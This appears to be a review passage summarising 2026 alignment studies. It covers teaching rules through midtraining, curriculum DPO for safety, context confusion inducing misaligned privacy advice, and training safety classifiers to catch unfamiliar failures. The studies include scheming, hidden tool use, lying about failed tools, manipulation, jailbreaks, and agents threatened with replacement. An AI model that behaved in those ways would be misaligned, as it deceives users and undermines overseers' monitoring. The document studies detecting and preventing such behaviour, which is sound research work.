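### Rules without demonstrations

A developer cannot demonstrate every kind of good conduct, so midtraining would be most valuable if it taught a model to follow rules it had only read about. Baines and colleagues tested this with the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. The examples demonstrated only five of the rules, but the texts covered all seven, including one that excludes crews that have already made three runs that week and one that settles some ties in favour of crews with more deferrals.

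The models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the texts. On the other two rules, GLM-4.5-Air chose correctly in 53% of cases with the texts and 19% without them. The larger Gemma model chose correctly in 37% with them and 26% without. These gains depended partly on worked examples of the two rules in the texts, and they shrank when the researchers replaced the examples with general descriptions.

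Baines and colleagues invented a programming language, "Python 4", in which every line ends with two semicolons and a statement can be true, false or "Perhaps". They trained models on descriptions of all its rules, then on programs that used only half of them. During the second stage, the models used the other half less and less. The programs may have taught them that Python 4 code does not contain those features. Kempf and colleagues' image classifiers seem to have learned something similar from sketches that never showed a lion or a pizza.

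The method of later training also mattered. Charter texts made only an 8-percentage-point difference in a Gemma 4 model trained with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations and without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often considered the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but still chose the cheapest crew. Baines and colleagues also cite OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, which found that the effects of midtraining tend to disappear after reasoning training.

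These findings do not contradict the successes at Anthropic. Li and colleagues used demonstrations that agreed with their spec, and Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmlessness. Neither study tested the effect of contrary examples.

The stress test was limited to dispatch, a simple task with little moral content, and to three related groups of models. The researchers trained only one model for most conditions, so small differences may be due to chance, though the drop from 90% to 13% is unlikely to be. They also expect AI companies to have better midtraining methods than the public ones copied for the test.

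### Changing the order of the examples

A developer may improve how a model behaves in rare cases without collecting more examples of them. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) changed how a model trains on its existing safety data. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to the same request, one safe and one unsafe. Training makes the safe response more likely than it is under a fixed reference copy of the model.

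Ordinary DPO takes the pairs in random order, but Kumar and colleagues sorted them by difficulty. They counted a pair as easy if the untrained model's answer was already closer to the safe response. They divided the sorted pairs into three stages, each of which started with its easiest pairs and gradually added harder ones. After each stage, the partly trained model became the new reference.

One experiment compared a new safety training method with ordinary DPO on three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. Some harm categories, such as malware and fraud, each made up less than 5% of the training prompts. Together, these rare categories accounted for 14% of the training prompts but 39% of the test prompts. The models gave harmful responses to 7.5% of the test prompts in these categories after training with the new method, compared with 29.7% after ordinary DPO on the same data.

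Rare cases can evidently improve without new data. But sorting by difficulty does not use the categories, and it did not favour the rare ones. In the common categories, harmful responses fell from 16.5% to 4.4%, a 73% cut, compared with 75% in the rare ones. The paper emphasises that the rare categories improved by more percentage points, but they also started from a higher rate.

Order also explains only part of the gain. The next table shows the average harmful response rates across all three models and three sets of test prompts.

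| Training method | Harmful responses |
|---|---|
| Random order (ordinary DPO) | 23.5% |
| Fixed order from easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Three stages with a new reference for each, random order within stages | 19.1% |
| Gradually admitting harder pairs, one stage | 13.9% |
| Full method | 9.9% |

Gradually admitting harder pairs also means that the model trains on them less often, because they become available only near the end, while easy pairs are available from the start. Under the paper's formula, the hardest quarter of the pairs in a stage supplies about 6% of the training samples. The method therefore gives hard pairs less weight, whereas Loukas and colleagues recommend giving rare inputs more. These approaches are compatible because a rare request isn't necessarily hard. But some of the method's benefit may come from giving hard pairs less weight rather than from the order.

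The choice of starting models also matters, because all three had their safety training removed beforehand and had to learn safe conduct from these pairs. When Kumar and colleagues applied ordinary DPO to the original versions, fewer than 7% of responses were harmful on every set of test prompts, so the new method could improve little. The new method also lowered scores on a test of general knowledge by one to three points.

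Before any training, the researchers discarded 88% of the pairs in two public datasets. In one of them, an AI judge rated 82% of the preferred responses unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer, even if both were unsafe. In Dispatch, a 2% share of contrary examples was enough to change a model's behavior, so adding a large public dataset without checking it could do more harm than good.

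### Good advice in the wrong context

Checking each example may still not be enough. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues show that examples with the right answer for their own context can teach a model the wrong answer for another. In one experiment, on privacy, they trained four small open models on about 1,000 questions for which the right advice is to keep or share data. For example, a wildlife survey should keep its full sound recordings, because researchers may later identify other species in them.

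They then asked the models about personal data, such as the background sounds that a smart-home service records in people's houses. The models gave misaligned answers to between 0.2% and 2.4% of these questions before training, and to between 11.9% and 31.2% afterwards. On three broader alignment tests, the rate rose by less than one percentage point, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

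The training data never showed when keeping data is wrong, so it fits the rules "keep the data" and "keep the data if nobody's privacy is at stake" equally well. General safety data doesn't distinguish between these rules either. Adding as many as 4,000 safe answers on other subjects, four times the size of the original training set, did not reliably reduce the misaligned answers. Adding 50 good answers about personal data brought the rate back to roughly where it had started.

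Bakman and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models. Questions about research data and personal data produced similar internal representations, and training shifted both in similar ways. When the researchers made the representations less similar during training, the models gave fewer misaligned answers in most settings, though they fitted the training answers somewhat less well. Rephrasing the test questions reduced the effect but did not remove it, so shared wording explained only part of it.

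The test was deliberately difficult, with training and test questions written in matching pairs by a language model, so the rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The 50 corrective examples came from the same collection as the test questions, so they were especially well suited to the test. But the researchers found a milder version of the problem in Dolly, an existing public dataset. Training on questions such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre made models more likely to say which group of job applicants to avoid.

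Finding out which contexts are at risk is the hard part for a developer. Someone checking advice on wildlife recordings would have no obvious reason to add questions about smart homes. Deitz's work on curb ramps raised the same difficulty.

### Broader training for safety classifiers

Some developers use a safety classifier, a separate model that reads conversations and flags unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on more kinds of failure helps a classifier detect a kind that was not in its training data. They started with a narrow training set of harmful and harmless conversations. For each of seven other kinds of failure, they added the remaining six to the training set and measured how many cases of the excluded kind the classifier caught. They set the threshold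 so that the classifier flagged 1% of ordinary safe conversations.

The six added kinds could help only because one of them resembles the seventh. To control for this, Feng and colleagues also trained six separate classifiers, each with one added kind, and counted a case as caught if any of the six flagged it. If variety has a benefit of its own, the single broad classifier should catch more than the six together. The table gives averages over six sizes and types of model, calculated from the published results.

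| Kind of failure in the test | Narrow data | Any of six separate classifiers | One broad classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | 29% | 59% | 76% |
| Hidden use of tools | 1% | 13% | 21% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | under 1% | 21% | 16% |
| Extreme flattery | 46% | 56% | 53% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards) | 32% | 52% | 47% |
| Advice that manipulates the user | 77% | 87% | 79% |

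For scheming, the broad classifier did better than the six separate ones with every model. For manipulative advice, it did worse than the separate ones with every model, and with two of the six models it also did worse than the classifier trained on narrow data. The other results varied between models. Feng and colleagues conclude that diverse data helps with some unfamiliar failures but that developers should not rely on it alone.

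The comparison is somewhat unfair to diverse data. Each of the six separate classifiers can flag a different 1% of safe conversations, so together they may raise up to six times as many false alarms as the broad classifier. This could explain some of their advantage on flattery and jailbreaks. Compared with narrow data, broad training raised the average for every kind of failure, though by only about one point for manipulative advice. But the broad training set also contained more unsafe conversations, so part of the improvement may come from the larger number of examples. Even the broad classifiers caught only 3% of the insecure code.

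### Which additions helped

Small additions worked best when they included cases on which the intended rule and a rival rule give different answers. The 164 conflicting assignments in Dispatch and the 50 answers about personal data both included such cases. The thousands of ambiguous assignments and general safety answers lacked them and had little effect on which rule a model followed. Written explanations could also determine which rule it followed, as long as no later examples contradicted them.

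The classifier results are harder to explain this way. Nobody identified the rule the narrow classifiers learned, so it is unclear why they learned to detect scheming from the other failures but not insecure code. Kumar and colleagues' gains also need a different explanation, because they came from the same pairs of responses.

The sizes of these effects cannot be ranked, because the experiments measured different outcomes (a choice between two crews, a harmful reply, a missed alarm) and the models had different starting points. Kumar and colleagues had to teach safe conduct to models that had lost it, while Bakman and colleagues' 50 examples only had to restore conduct the models had shown before. Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues used similar tests of agents threatened with replacement, but on different models with different starting rates, so their final figures of 5% and 1%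 do not show which method works better.
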